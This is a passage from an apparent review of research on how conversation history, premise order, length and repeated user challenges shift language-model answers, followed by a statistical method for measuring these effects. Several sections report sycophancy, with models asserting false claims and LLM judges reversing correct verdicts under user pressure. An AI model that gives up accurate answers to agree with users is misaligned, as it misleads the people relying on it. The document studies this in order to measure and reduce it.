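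The corrected direction suggests an explanation other than conformity. Without earlier exchanges, the two small models rejected nearly all the code, including much that Temkit considered good. The earlier exchanges contained accurate verdicts, and the models may have learned the standard from them. Consistent with this, verdicts moved toward the history when it agreed with the expected answer (+0.055) and away from it when it disagreed (−0.116), so in both cases they moved toward the expected answer. Temkit counted "yes" as the expected answer for the borderline items, which makes the pattern weaker evidence than it would be with clear items alone. Still, a verdict from a fresh context isn't necessarily better if the history contains reliable examples of the standard.

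Models also said "yes" somewhat more often after mostly bad items than after mostly good ones, which looks like a contrast effect. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes a test for this in which a model rates how relevant documents are to a search. The same moderately relevant documents come after either irrelevant or highly relevant ones in a single batch. According to Temkit's summary, the model judged documents more strictly after highly relevant ones. Similarly, Parducci found that a bad deed seems milder to people after a worse one.

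Temkit also had three models judge all 21 items of a kind in one conversation, so their earlier verdicts stayed in the history. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes the rise to the accumulating verdicts, but an appendix acknowledges that the items also got worse, so even a perfect judge would have said "no" more often. When good and bad items alternated, there was no significant drift.

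In the main experiment, bad items always came with "no" and good items with "yes", so the effect of the items is hard to separate from the effect of the verdicts. Contrast with earlier bad items could make a model more likely to say "yes" to the next item, while imitation of the earlier "no" verdicts could make it less likely, and the two effects could partly cancel. Replacing each verdict with "noted" would show the effect of the items alone, and giving the same items wrong verdicts would show whether the model imitates the verdicts.

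## Conversation length and repeated challenge

A long conversation usually has more tokens and more turns than a short one, and often more challenges to the model's answers. Any of the three could change a model's judgment, and each can increase with little change in the others. A user who pastes in a 50-page contract adds many tokens but only one turn. Twenty short greetings add many turns but few tokens, and one message disputing an answer adds a challenge but little length.

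*Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) quotes a 2025 statement by OpenAI that its safeguards "can be less reliable in long interactions". The statement concerns safeguards rather than judgments in general, and does not identify which of the three quantities is responsible. Temkit's results suggest that length alone may not matter much, since verdicts shifted about as far after 5 earlier exchanges as after 50.

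### The same question after 1 to 21 turns

Neergaard and colleagues gave three small open-weight models 999 questions from BoolQ, a set of factual yes-or-no questions, and also allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each question came either alone or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were of four kinds:

- Procedural turns asked the model to confirm, for example, that it wouldn't guess.
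- Related turns asked about the topic of the final question.
- Underspecified turns asked similar things about invented terms.
- Misleading turns also used invented terms, but pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

These are the results when the question came alone:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 19% | 10% |
| Phi-4-mini | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 44% | 42% |

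Neergaard and colleagues then estimated how the odds of a right answer against a wrong one changed as the conversation got longer. The odds rose in eight of the twelve combinations of model and dialogue type, showed no clear change in three and fell in one.

The exception was Qwen2.5, which became slightly less accurate after misleading turns and also said "I don't know" less often. When the question came alone, 79% of its yes-or-no answers were right. The study doesn't make clear whether its estimate of the drop applies to each added turn or to each step of five turns. The estimate implies an accuracy of about 74% by turn 21 in the first case and 78% in the second. With twelve comparisons, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in ten. Longer misleading conversations also contained more attempts to mislead, so the drop can't be attributed to length.

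The eight improvements are also poor evidence that length helps, because the procedural turns included advice on how to answer. At baseline, only 24% of DeepSeek's yes-or-no answers were right, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. It may have tended to give one answer until the earlier turns disrupted that tendency.

### When the answer depends on earlier turns

Much longer conversations may do little harm if each question stands on its own. *LLM Robustness under Extended Contexts* tested seven open-weight models on a long series of trivia questions. The rate of made-up answers stayed stable up to 400 turns and 75,000 tokens. Inserting correct answers into the history made performance worse, possibly because the inserted text didn't resemble the models' own writing.

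*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, also found no reliable difference between short and long conversations in any of 11 models. This is weaker evidence, because the conversations had different content, only 38 of the 200 counted as long, and none went beyond 11 turns.

Length did matter in Atri et al. (2026), *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, which tested whether models could keep to a particular time period over several turns. The models often drifted toward present-day assumptions even though they knew the right facts, and they did so more often as the conversation grew. The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues also required the model to carry information forward, and accuracy fell with length even when the history contained no errors. Length may therefore do more harm when an answer depends on earlier turns, though no experiment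 here directly compares such questions with ones that stand alone.

### Whether drift keeps growing

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested whether small departures from a user's goal accumulate, so that a long enough conversation always goes wrong. They used two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2 7B. At each turn they measured the KL divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

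In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for conflicting changes. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer task, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and an LLM judge's average rating rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

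Dongre and colleagues argue that something pulls a drifting model back. Write D for the divergence at turn t. They fitted the line

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t),

where a negative b means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, around a level of −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, b was −1.05 and the level 14.8.

Pure noise around a fixed level would also give a b of about −1. If each turn's value were drawn independently with an average of 15, a turn at 20 would be followed by a drop of 5 on average, even though nothing was pulling the model back. One fit, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, contradicts the theory. Its b of −2.44 would make each swing around the level 44% larger than the last, but that estimate is probably unreliable because the task has only eight turns.

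The better-supported finding is that divergence didn't grow steadily over these short conversations. A model can also differ from GPT-4.1 and still serve the user well, so divergence isn't necessarily error.

Claims about changes from turn to turn need particular care because neighboring turns tend to be alike. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Ferdinand M., 2026) analyzed 202 conversations and checked the findings on held-out data. Findings that relied on treating every turn as independent replicated 9.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for findings from methods that accounted for the dependence between turns. The data came from only four users, one of whom supplied most of it.

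### Stated beliefs after debate or reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a long task and then asked the question again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In others, a model read long political texts or did its own research online before answering political survey questions. The table gives the share of answers that changed:

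| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Grok 4, which took part only in reading and research, changed most after reading, at 27.2%. The debate figures aren't directly comparable with the others because the questions were different.

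Geng and colleagues also varied the length of one-sided persuasion from 2 to 10 rounds. The models' stated beliefs changed early and then settled, while their actions kept changing. Each action was a choice of tool that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant.

The reading experiment used texts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, while progressive texts tended to have an effect early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive, which left less room to move in that direction. Longer excerpts also contain more argument, so this comparison doesn't show that length itself changed the models' answers.

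To test whether particular arguments caused the changes in answers, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences closest to each survey topic. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers with the full text and 83% to 90% with the masked versions, across three conservative works and ten survey questions. They conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. But a book can make related arguments in many places, so the remaining text may still have contained persuasive ones.

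The shares in the table also count changes in both directions. GPT-5's answers moved a net 7.2 percentage points toward conservative positions after conservative texts, and a net 1.4 points toward progressive positions after progressive texts. Both net shifts are well below its 13.5% rate of change, so many of the changes canceled out. Some of the changes were probably random variation, which a control with neutral text of the same length could measure.

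### When a challenge is a reason to change an answer

A model should change its answer when a user gives it a good reason it hadn't considered. For example, if the user points out that a calculation used 30 days for February, the model should correct the result.

A bare "Are you sure?" is weaker evidence, but it can still be informative. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and its user questions 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The doubt triples the odds that the answer is wrong, from 1:9 to 1:3. The model should now be 75% sure, which is still enough to keep its answer. If the user repeats the doubt without learning anything new, the model's confidence should hardly change again, because someone who doubted the answer once is likely to do so again whether or not it is right.

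A user's doubt can also prompt a model to check its work. If the model finds a mistake, it has a good reason to change its answer, even though the user didn't give one.

Kim and Khashabi found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that language models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user raised it in a follow-up message than when the models saw both sides at once.

### Judges questioned after a verdict

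*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested what happens when someone challenges an LLM judge after it has decided. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compared 100 pairs of replies to users' requests. Two of the 200 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the original prompt, and none changed when they neutrally asked the judge to reconsider.

Challenges that favored the losing reply reversed 49% of verdicts. These challenges were expressions of doubt, claims that experts disagreed, or reasons. Claims that experts disagreed had the highest reversal rate, at 74%.

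For the pairs with human ratings, 64% of the reversals moved away from the reply that people preferred, mostly because the judges' initial verdicts were right more often than wrong. When challenged, the judges were still slightly more likely to reverse a wrong verdict (54%) than a right one (45%).

In a second version, Dutta and Moharir chose which reply each challenge favored without regard to the verdict, so about half the challenges supported the judge's verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Verdicts didn't shift toward the favored reply overall, and the published figures imply that slightly more than half the changes went away from it. Only about 18% of the challenges that opposed the verdict can have succeeded, compared with 49% in the first version. The two versions must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in the wording of the challenges.

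Dutta and Moharir combine these results in an Evaluation Robustness Score:

ERS = 1 − (PS + DS)/2.

PS is the share of verdicts that change after a challenge. DS is the increase in verdicts for the favored reply compared with neutral reconsideration, and counts as zero if there is no increase. In the first version, every change is toward the favored reply, so PS and DS are both 0.49 and the score is 0.51. In the second, PS is 0.194 and DS is zero, so the score is 0.903.

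The scores differ partly because the first version counted the same reversals twice. Another problem is that a judge would score a perfect 1 by never changing its verdicts, even if they were wrong and the challenges gave good reasons to change them.

More challenges didn't always mean more reversals. In a sequence of three, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after the first challenge, 39.0% after the second and 18.6% after the third. The three types of challenge always came in the same order, with the appeal to experts second, so the peak probably reflects the type of challenge more than the number of challenges.

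### What a single flip rate mixes together

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Researchers often summarize it with a flip rate, the share of answers that change after a challenge. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) showed how much this rate depends on the test. They replayed a question and a model's answer, added one line from the user, and asked for the answer again. In a control, they left out only the user's line. The effect of the line is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

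They tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short moral stories. These are the effects, in percentage points, for four of them:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, steadiness rankings under challenges that stated an opinion were almost unrelated to rankings under challenges that expressed doubt, with an average correlation of −0.01. For example, Sonnet 4.6 would rank as much steadier than Sonnet 5 when challenged with opinions, but as less steady when challenged with doubt. Rankings agreed closely across different strengths of opinion (0.82) and across different strengths of doubt (0.88).

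The choice of questions also matters. Huang and Zhang first asked each model about each story 21 times. If p is the share of answers on one side, then

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

is 0 when the answers all agree and 1 when they split evenly. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when u was at least 0.35 than when it was 0. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on ten close stories and 17.5 on those where its answers had all agreed. A test with equal numbers of each would put the effect at about 55, more than double the 25.5 in the table.

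Some flips are a return to a model's usual answer. When Huang and Zhang replayed an answer that a model gave only in a minority of runs, the opposing opinion raised the flip rate by 32 to 77 points in nine of ten models. Other lines had similar effects, almost regardless of their content. Pressure also made models say "no" more often in yes-or-no tests, whether they were asked if an act was wrong or if it was acceptable. Researchers who ask only one of these questions could mistake the shift toward "no" for a change of moral view.

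Arithmetic problems made it possible to tell corrections from capitulation, which a flip rate counts in the same way. Under four of the six polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% in the control, and 85% to 94% of the replies with calculations were right. In response to the opposing opinion, Sonnet gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When Haiku showed no calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

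### Disagreement over 25 turns

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had another model play a persistent but mistaken user for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions contained false factual assumptions. The conversation ended if the tested model asserted the false claim as its own view. The table gives the share of conversations that had ended this way:

| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
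|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

On 100 questions that assumed a stereotype, the rates by turn 25 were lower, from 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The factual figures include 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model had not stated the correct position at the start.

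These shares are cumulative, so they can only rise with length. A more informative measure is how often a model gives in among the conversations where it has held out so far. For Claude Sonnet 5, this was 34% during turns 6 to 10 and 7% during turns 21 to 25. The questions on which the model was easiest to sway dropped out first, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that it became more resistant.

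Much of the effect came from the content of the challenges rather than the number of turns. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had asserted the false claim in 50% of conversations when the simulated user responded to its replies, and in 20% when the user followed a fixed script. In the four models with visible reasoning, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the replies that asserted the false claim, so loss of knowledge doesn't explain most of the failures.

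Pressure can be less effective when it is spread over several turns. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Grok-4.2-Reasoning's reasoning showed sycophancy at an average rate of 37% under single-turn pressure and 11% under multi-turn pressure. For Mistral-Small-4, the rates were 61% and 57%.

### Attributing a statement to a speaker

A model's verdict on a statement can change when the statement is presented as dialogue, even if no one challenges the model or adds turns to its conversation. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026) presented the same answer to a question in two ways. In one, the model judged whether a statement was correct. In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 answered it, and the model judged whether Speaker 2 was correct.

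Average accuracy can hide a model's greater tendency to agree when a speaker makes a statement. Suppose a model accepts 60% of true statements and 20% of false ones with no speaker, but 75% and 35% when a speaker makes them. With equal numbers of true and false statements, its accuracy is 70% in both cases. The Dialogic Deference Score is the change in accuracy on true statements minus the change on false ones. Here it is 15 − (−15) = 30, twice the 15-point rise in agreement.

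In the published version, Rabbani and colleagues report an average absolute score of 15.9 points across five models, while accuracy changed by less than 2 points. The score counts the shift twice, so 15.9 points corresponds to a change in agreement of about 8 points.

Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average over subjects. In an earlier version with four models, GPT-4o had an overall score of −1.1, but it scored −53 on graduate-level science, where it became more skeptical of speakers, and +58 on personal disputes from Reddit, where it became more agreeable. In a separate test of GPT-4o-mini, labeling the second speaker as an LLM instead of a user lowered the score by 17.7 points.

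Part of the shift may be a reasonable difference in interpretation, because the two versions may not be quite the same question. One item asked what archaeologists spend most of their time doing, and the answer given was "Digging". GPT-4o-mini rejected this as too simple when it was presented as "the correct answer", but accepted it as a speaker's reply. People also tend to apply a looser standard to a one-word reply in conversation than to a formal statement.

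## How to measure order and length effects

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether order and length affect a model's answers to yes-or-no questions that rest on four premises each. One item might use these premises:

- The shop refunds a coat if it comes back unworn within 30 days of purchase, and not otherwise.
- Lena bought the coat on March 3.
- The shop got the coat back on March 28.
- Nobody wore the coat.

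The question is whether Lena gets a refund, and the right answer is "yes". In about half the items the right answer should be "no", for example because Lena returned the coat on April 28. Otherwise a model that always answered "yes" would look accurate and unaffected by order.

### Checking the answer in every order

Four premises have 24 possible orders, and the right answer must be the same in all of them. This condition holds here because each premise makes sense without the others. The prompt should also state that the premises are in random order, so that the model has no reason to treat the order as a hint.

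When a program generates the items, it can compute each answer from the underlying facts instead of the text. Jiang and Zhai did this for their puzzles about lines of people. When they rewrote the puzzles in 31 vocabularies, they also ran 871 consistency checks to confirm that nothing else had changed. If people write the items, someone who hasn't seen the original should answer the reordered versions.

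Researchers can also check each item by removing one premise at a time. If any one of the four premises above is missing, nobody can tell whether Lena gets a refund. But if the coat came back on April 28, the answer is "no" whether or not anyone wore it, so only three premises matter. "No" items can therefore be easier than "yes" items, and researchers should report results for the two groups separately as well as together.

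### Choosing the orders

The choice of orders determines what the evaluation estimates:

| Orders | What they estimate |
|---|---|
| All 24 | The average over orders, and the best and worst order for each item |
| A random sample, drawn separately for each item | The same average, with more uncertainty |
| Forward, reverse and random | The effect of those particular arrangements |
| Orders found by searching for failures | The worst case |

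Four premises have only 24 possible orders, so all of them can be tested, but eight premises have 40,320. With that many, a random sample gives a fair estimate of the average, though it can miss rare failures. If a model fails in 3 of an item's 24 orders, a random sample of four orders misses all three 56% of the time. Jiang and Zhai's control for order used one reshuffle per puzzle, which is enough to estimate the average difference between two random orders, but not to find out whether a particular puzzle has an order that makes the model fail.

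A researcher who can test only four orders can choose a balanced set. If the premises are labeled A to D, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each premise in every position once and directly after each of the others once.

A researcher who searches for failures, as was done for the reordered word problems in R-GSM, learns little about how a model performs on the average order and can mistake chance failures for an order effect. If a model is right 90% of the time whatever the order, and the researcher tries each of the 24 orders once, there is a 92% chance of at least one failure. The researcher therefore has to rerun the apparent worst order before concluding that the order caused the failure.

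### A ladder of conditions

To find out what a conversation adds, the researcher can present the same premises in five conditions. Each one changes one thing compared with the row above it:

| Condition | What the model receives | What the change isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The case as ordinary prose, in one message | |
| List | The four premises as a list, in one message | Rewording |
| Turns | One premise per message, with the reply "Noted" after each | Division into turns |
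| Padded turns | The same messages, with neutral filler as long as the model's own replies | Length |
| Own replies | The same messages, with the replies the model really wrote | Content of the replies |

All five conditions end with the same question. Suppose accuracy is 92% in Original, 90% in List, 85% in Turns, 84% in Padded turns and 70% in Own replies. Of the 22 points lost between Original and Own replies, rewording would account for 2, the division into turns for 5, length for 1 and the content of the model's replies for 14.

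*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* covers every condition in the table except List. Its five models lost 18.6 points on average between Original and Own replies, but without List we can't tell how much of that drop came from rewording. Laban and colleagues included Original, List and Own replies, but no neutral replies.

The researcher has to run Own replies first, because the filler must match those replies in length. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* matched word counts, but a later check on Qwen3-14B found that token counts still differed substantially. Matching token counts instead, using the model's own tokenizer, avoids this.

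The filler should also contain no judgments. Temkit's "neutral" histories consisted of verdicts on other items, half "yes" and half "no". A shift after such a history could be caused by the earlier judgments specifically or by having any earlier conversation at all. Telling these apart requires a history without judgments.

The user's messages should follow the same fixed script in Turns, Padded turns and Own replies. The simulated user then can't react to what the model writes, so the results don't include any help or harm from a real user's corrections.

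The next step is to run each condition in each of the chosen orders, except perhaps Original, whose prose may make sense in only one order. Changing the order also changes what the model writes in Own replies, but not in Padded turns, where the replies have no content that could change. If reversing the premises lowers the probability of "yes" by 5 percentage points in Padded turns and by 15 in Own replies, about 10 points of the drop in Own replies come from the effect of order on the model's own replies.

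Padded turns tests only one length. A researcher can measure how the effect grows with length by putting, for example, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of filler before the list of premises and plotting accuracy against length. The whole curve is more reliable than an estimate of the single length at which the model seems to break down. When Jiang and Zhai simulated repeating their experiment with 200 new pairs at each puzzle size, GPT-5's agreement between versions first fell below 85% at the same size as in the original experiment in only half of the simulations.

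### How often the model disagrees with itself

A model's answers vary by chance, so the researcher has to send each prompt several times. With 200 items, five conditions, four orders and ten repeats, the evaluation needs 40,000 final answers.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other. Two answers, one from each order, disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Most of this disagreement would occur even if the order stayed the same. Two answers from the first order disagree 32% of the time, and two from the second disagree 48% of the time, for an average of 40%. The change of order adds only 4 percentage points.

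Those 4 points are the square of the difference between the two probabilities, since (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. This is always true. Write p and q for the probabilities of "yes" in the two orders, and assume that the answers come from separate, independent calls. The chance of disagreement between the orders is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

The average chance of disagreement within an order is

½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = p + q − p² − q².

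Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)².

With a third possible answer, such as "can't tell", the excess is half the sum of the squared differences for each answer.

Because the shift is squared, a small excess can reflect a substantial effect. When Jiang and Zhai reshuffled the premises, GPT-4.1's answers disagreed 3.8 percentage points more often than when the prompts were identical. If both orders were equally noisy, the average squared shift was 0.038. The probability of a "yes" could have shifted by about 19 points on every puzzle, or about 4% of puzzles could have gone from a certain "yes" to a certain "no" or the reverse while the rest stayed the same.

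The assumption of equal noise matters because Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original prompts. In the example above, repeating only the 0.8 order would give an excess of 12 points instead of 4, and repeating only the 0.6 order would give −4. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that repeating both versions would have been better.

Zarei and colleagues ran each order more than once when they tested judges of summaries. With the article last and no tie allowed, GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts between identical runs. Swapping the summaries changed 20.7% to 26.0% of verdicts, depending on the run. The difference from identical runs, about 6 to 11 points, corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of 24 to 33 points per pair of summaries.

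A researcher might instead estimate p and q from the repeats and square the difference, but chance differences inflate the result. With true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and ten calls per order, the squared difference would average 0.08, twice its true value. Comparing disagreement between orders with disagreement within each order avoids this problem, as long as no answer is compared with itself. For tests that edit one of the model's earlier replies, replaying the conversation unedited serves the same purpose as repeating a prompt.

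Identical prompts also can't show how much the answers depend on incidental wording. Zarei and colleagues compared two versions of their prompt that differed only in whether a tie was allowed. Even among comparisons where the judge named a winner both times, 10% to 24% of the verdicts changed. So if two conditions use slightly different instructions, a difference of a few points between them may come from the wording rather than from order or turns.

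### What to report

Average accuracy can stay the same while every answer becomes more likely to be "yes". This invented example has two items whose correct answer is "yes" and two whose correct answer is "no":

| Correct answer | "Yes", forward | "Yes", reverse | Accuracy, forward | Accuracy, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Yes | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| No | 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
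| No | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Four figures describe what happened:

- The signed shift is the average change in "yes" answers, here +20 points. It shows the direction of the effect.
- The size of the shift per item ignores direction, and is also 20 points here. If half the items had moved the other way, the signed shift would be 0 but the size would still be 20.
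- Worst-order accuracy takes each item's accuracy in its worst order and averages over items. Here it is 60%.
- Correctness in all orders is the chance that the model gets an item right once in every order. Here it is 50%.

The last three figures all look worse when the answers are noisy. If an item has a 70% chance of "yes" in both orders, the observed shares from ten calls per order will differ by about 16 points on average. Correctness in all orders also falls as the number of orders grows. A model with 97% accuracy in each of 24 orders would answer an item correctly in all of them only 48% of the time if its errors were independent. The researcher should therefore report the number of orders, and the same figures for an equal number of repeats in a single order. The researcher can also report Laban and colleagues' aptitude and unreliability measures for each condition, which describe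 the spread of scores between runs.

Changes can also cancel in real data. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on one version of Jiang and Zhai's puzzles and 72% on the other, but its answers went from right to wrong in 278 of the 1,800 pairs and from wrong to right in 314. Based on the two averages alone, the share of pairs it got right in both versions could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The actual share, R, was 54.6%.

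Agreement between orders isn't enough on its own either, because it can rise while accuracy falls. In one of Jiang and Zhai's experiments, disabling four attention heads (small components of the attention step) raised Qwen3-8B's agreement from 81% to 93%, but its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59% on the original puzzles and from 59.5% to 52% on the second versions.

A strong preference for one answer also produces agreement. A model that says "yes" 90% of the time, without regard to the item, agrees with itself 82% of the time. Jiang and Zhai correct for this with

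κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is calculated from the overall share of "yes" answers. Qwen3.5-9B's agreement reached 75.3% on lines of eight people, but its average κ over all sizes was 0.

### Labels, near-certain answers and unreadable replies

If the model answers with a letter, the researcher should run every item in every order, both with A meaning "yes" and with A meaning "no". The researcher then translates the letters back into answers and reports the average across both assignments as well as the results for each. When Kang swapped the letters, 4 of 13 question pairs changed between passing and failing the test of the QQ equality.

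Yes-or-no answers need a similar check, because a model may favor the word "yes" or "no" itself. The researcher can ask "Does Lena get a refund?" in half the calls and "Does the shop refuse Lena a refund?" in the other half. Huang and Zhang measure the bias as

β = P("yes" to one wording) + P("yes" to the opposite wording) − 1.

A consistent model has β = 0. In the moral stories, β stayed within 6.6 points of zero when the user didn't challenge the model, but a challenge moved β by as much as 26.4 points toward "no". Researchers therefore have to measure β in every condition.

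Averaging the two wordings doesn't always remove the bias. Suppose a model would favor the refund 95% of the time without a preference for "yes", and that preference adds up to 10 points to the rate of "yes" answers for each wording. The rate for the first question can rise only 5 points, to 100%. The rate for the opposite question rises from 5% to 15%, so the model favors the refund in 85% of those answers. The average is 92.5%, not 95%.

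When a model's probability of "yes" is close to 0% or 100% on most items, as it was for Kang's model, it tends to change by either almost nothing or almost 100 percentage points. Repeating calls on the same items then adds little, so it is better to test more items and report the share whose answers flip.

If the researcher reads probabilities from the model instead of sampling replies, it is worth checking that they match how often the model gives each answer. Kang sampled 200 pairs of answers per order for a few question pairs, and the frequencies matched the probabilities. After finding that generating replies in batches could distort the samples, Kang repeated the check one reply at a time and got the same result.

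Some replies contain no readable answer, and their share can differ between conditions. In the first version of Temkit's study, 10.8% of replies had no readable answer when a model judged an item alone, compared with 7.0% after a mostly negative history. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share was about 22% in every condition, often because the model wrote that the answer depended on something.

Temkit also had to correct the program that extracted the verdicts. The program had 12 search patterns for "no" and 10 for "yes", and looked for "no" first. A more even version changed 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes". The magnitude of the effect, d, rose from 0.14 to 0.17 overall and from 0.07 to 0.12 for forum comments.

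Leaving out unreadable replies can make a model look more consistent than it was. Jiang and Zhai allowed Gemma-4-31B only 20 tokens, and it often started to reason instead of answering. Its answers agreed in 91.6% of pairs where both were readable, but in only 72.9% of all pairs when unreadable answers counted as disagreements.

One way to handle unreadable replies is to calculate the share of "yes" answers twice, counting them all as "yes" and then all as "no". With 60 "yes" answers, 30 "no" answers and 10 unreadable ones, the share of "yes" lies between 60% and 70%. Huang and Zhang used such bounds to confirm that unreadable replies couldn't have reversed the direction of their main yes-or-no and multiple-choice results.

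### Testing the difference

The same items appear in every order, so the researcher should compare each item with itself. If there is one answer per item in each of two orders, McNemar's test does this using only the items that changed. Write b for the number that went from right to wrong and c for the number that went from wrong to right. If order has no effect on average accuracy, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

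χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to p < 0.05. When b + c is 25 or less, Jiang and Zhai use an exact test based on coin tosses instead.

For GPT-5-mini, with b = 278 and c = 314, the statistic is 2.1 and p is about 0.15. In another run, with 4,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 had b = 247 and c = 384, which gives a statistic of 29.3 and p < 0.001. The number of changed answers was similar, but GPT-4.1's changes mostly went one way. McNemar's test only tests whether gains and losses balance, so it can't show that order makes no difference. Detecting changes that cancel requires the comparison with repeated prompts.

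A paired bootstrap is more flexible when a study has several orders, conditions and repeats. The researcher draws 200 items at random from the original 200, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn item must include all its answers, from every order, condition and repeat. The researcher recalculates the result for each of 10,000 such samples, and the middle 95% of these results form a confidence interval.

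Drawing individual calls instead would usually make the interval far too narrow, because it treats the 40,000 answers as independent when they come from only 200 items. If the 200 items came from 20 templates with different names and dates filled in, the items wouldn't be independent either, and the researcher should draw templates.

An evaluation with more items can detect smaller effects. With 200 pairs and 85% agreement, Jiang and Zhai's 95% interval for agreement was plus or minus 4.9 points. With 1,800 pairs, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.7 points in agreement between two setups tested on the same puzzles.

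### How much evidence a large dataset contains

Observations that belong together, such as answers from the same model, form a cluster. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. With m observations per cluster, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with independent observations by a factor called the design effect:

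1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Temkit's first version had 7,631 measured shifts from 11 models, or about 693 per model, and an ICC of 0.031. The design effect is 1 + 692 × 0.031, or about 22.5. Dividing 7,631 by 22.5 gives an effective sample size of about 339 independent observations. The correct standard error is therefore almost five times as large as one that ignores clustering by model.

Even an ICC as small as 0.031 matters when the clusters are this large. Collecting more data from the same 11 models would hardly help, and adding models would help much more, because with 11 models the equivalent number of independent observations can never exceed 11/0.031, or about 355.

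This calculation treats models as clusters, so it addresses how well the result would generalize to other models. To estimate how one model would do on new items, a researcher has to treat the items as clusters instead. Temkit points out that shifts for the same item are also correlated, which the figure of 339 does not account for.

### Correcting for many tests

The 24 orders form 276 pairs. If a researcher tested every pair on a model with no order effect, about 14 would reach p < 0.05 by chance.

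The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Temkit multiplied by 21, counting one overall test, one for each of 11 models, and three each for groups of history types, tasks and item types. This raised the p-value for Qwen3.5 4B from 0.022 to 0.46.

Holm's method gives the same protection against a false positive as Bonferroni but misses fewer real effects. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, raising any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. For p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni gives 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12, while Holm gives 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04.

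Neither method corrects for choosing the tests after seeing the data. Huang and Zhang applied Holm's method to nine main tests that they had picked after a first analysis, and they say the correction doesn't cover that choice. For the refund questions, the researcher could choose two main comparisons before the first call, forward against reverse order in List, and Padded turns against Own replies, and treat everything else as exploratory.

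## How to control these effects in an evaluation

Telling a model to judge carefully takes almost no effort, but it did not remove the order effect in the criminal cases. More reasoning effort nearly eliminated disagreement between versions of the puzzles about lines of people, except in puzzles with the longest lines. Most evaluations therefore also need a procedure that limits or cancels the effect. Researchers who control a model's weights can change how it handles order.

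### Fresh contexts and balanced histories

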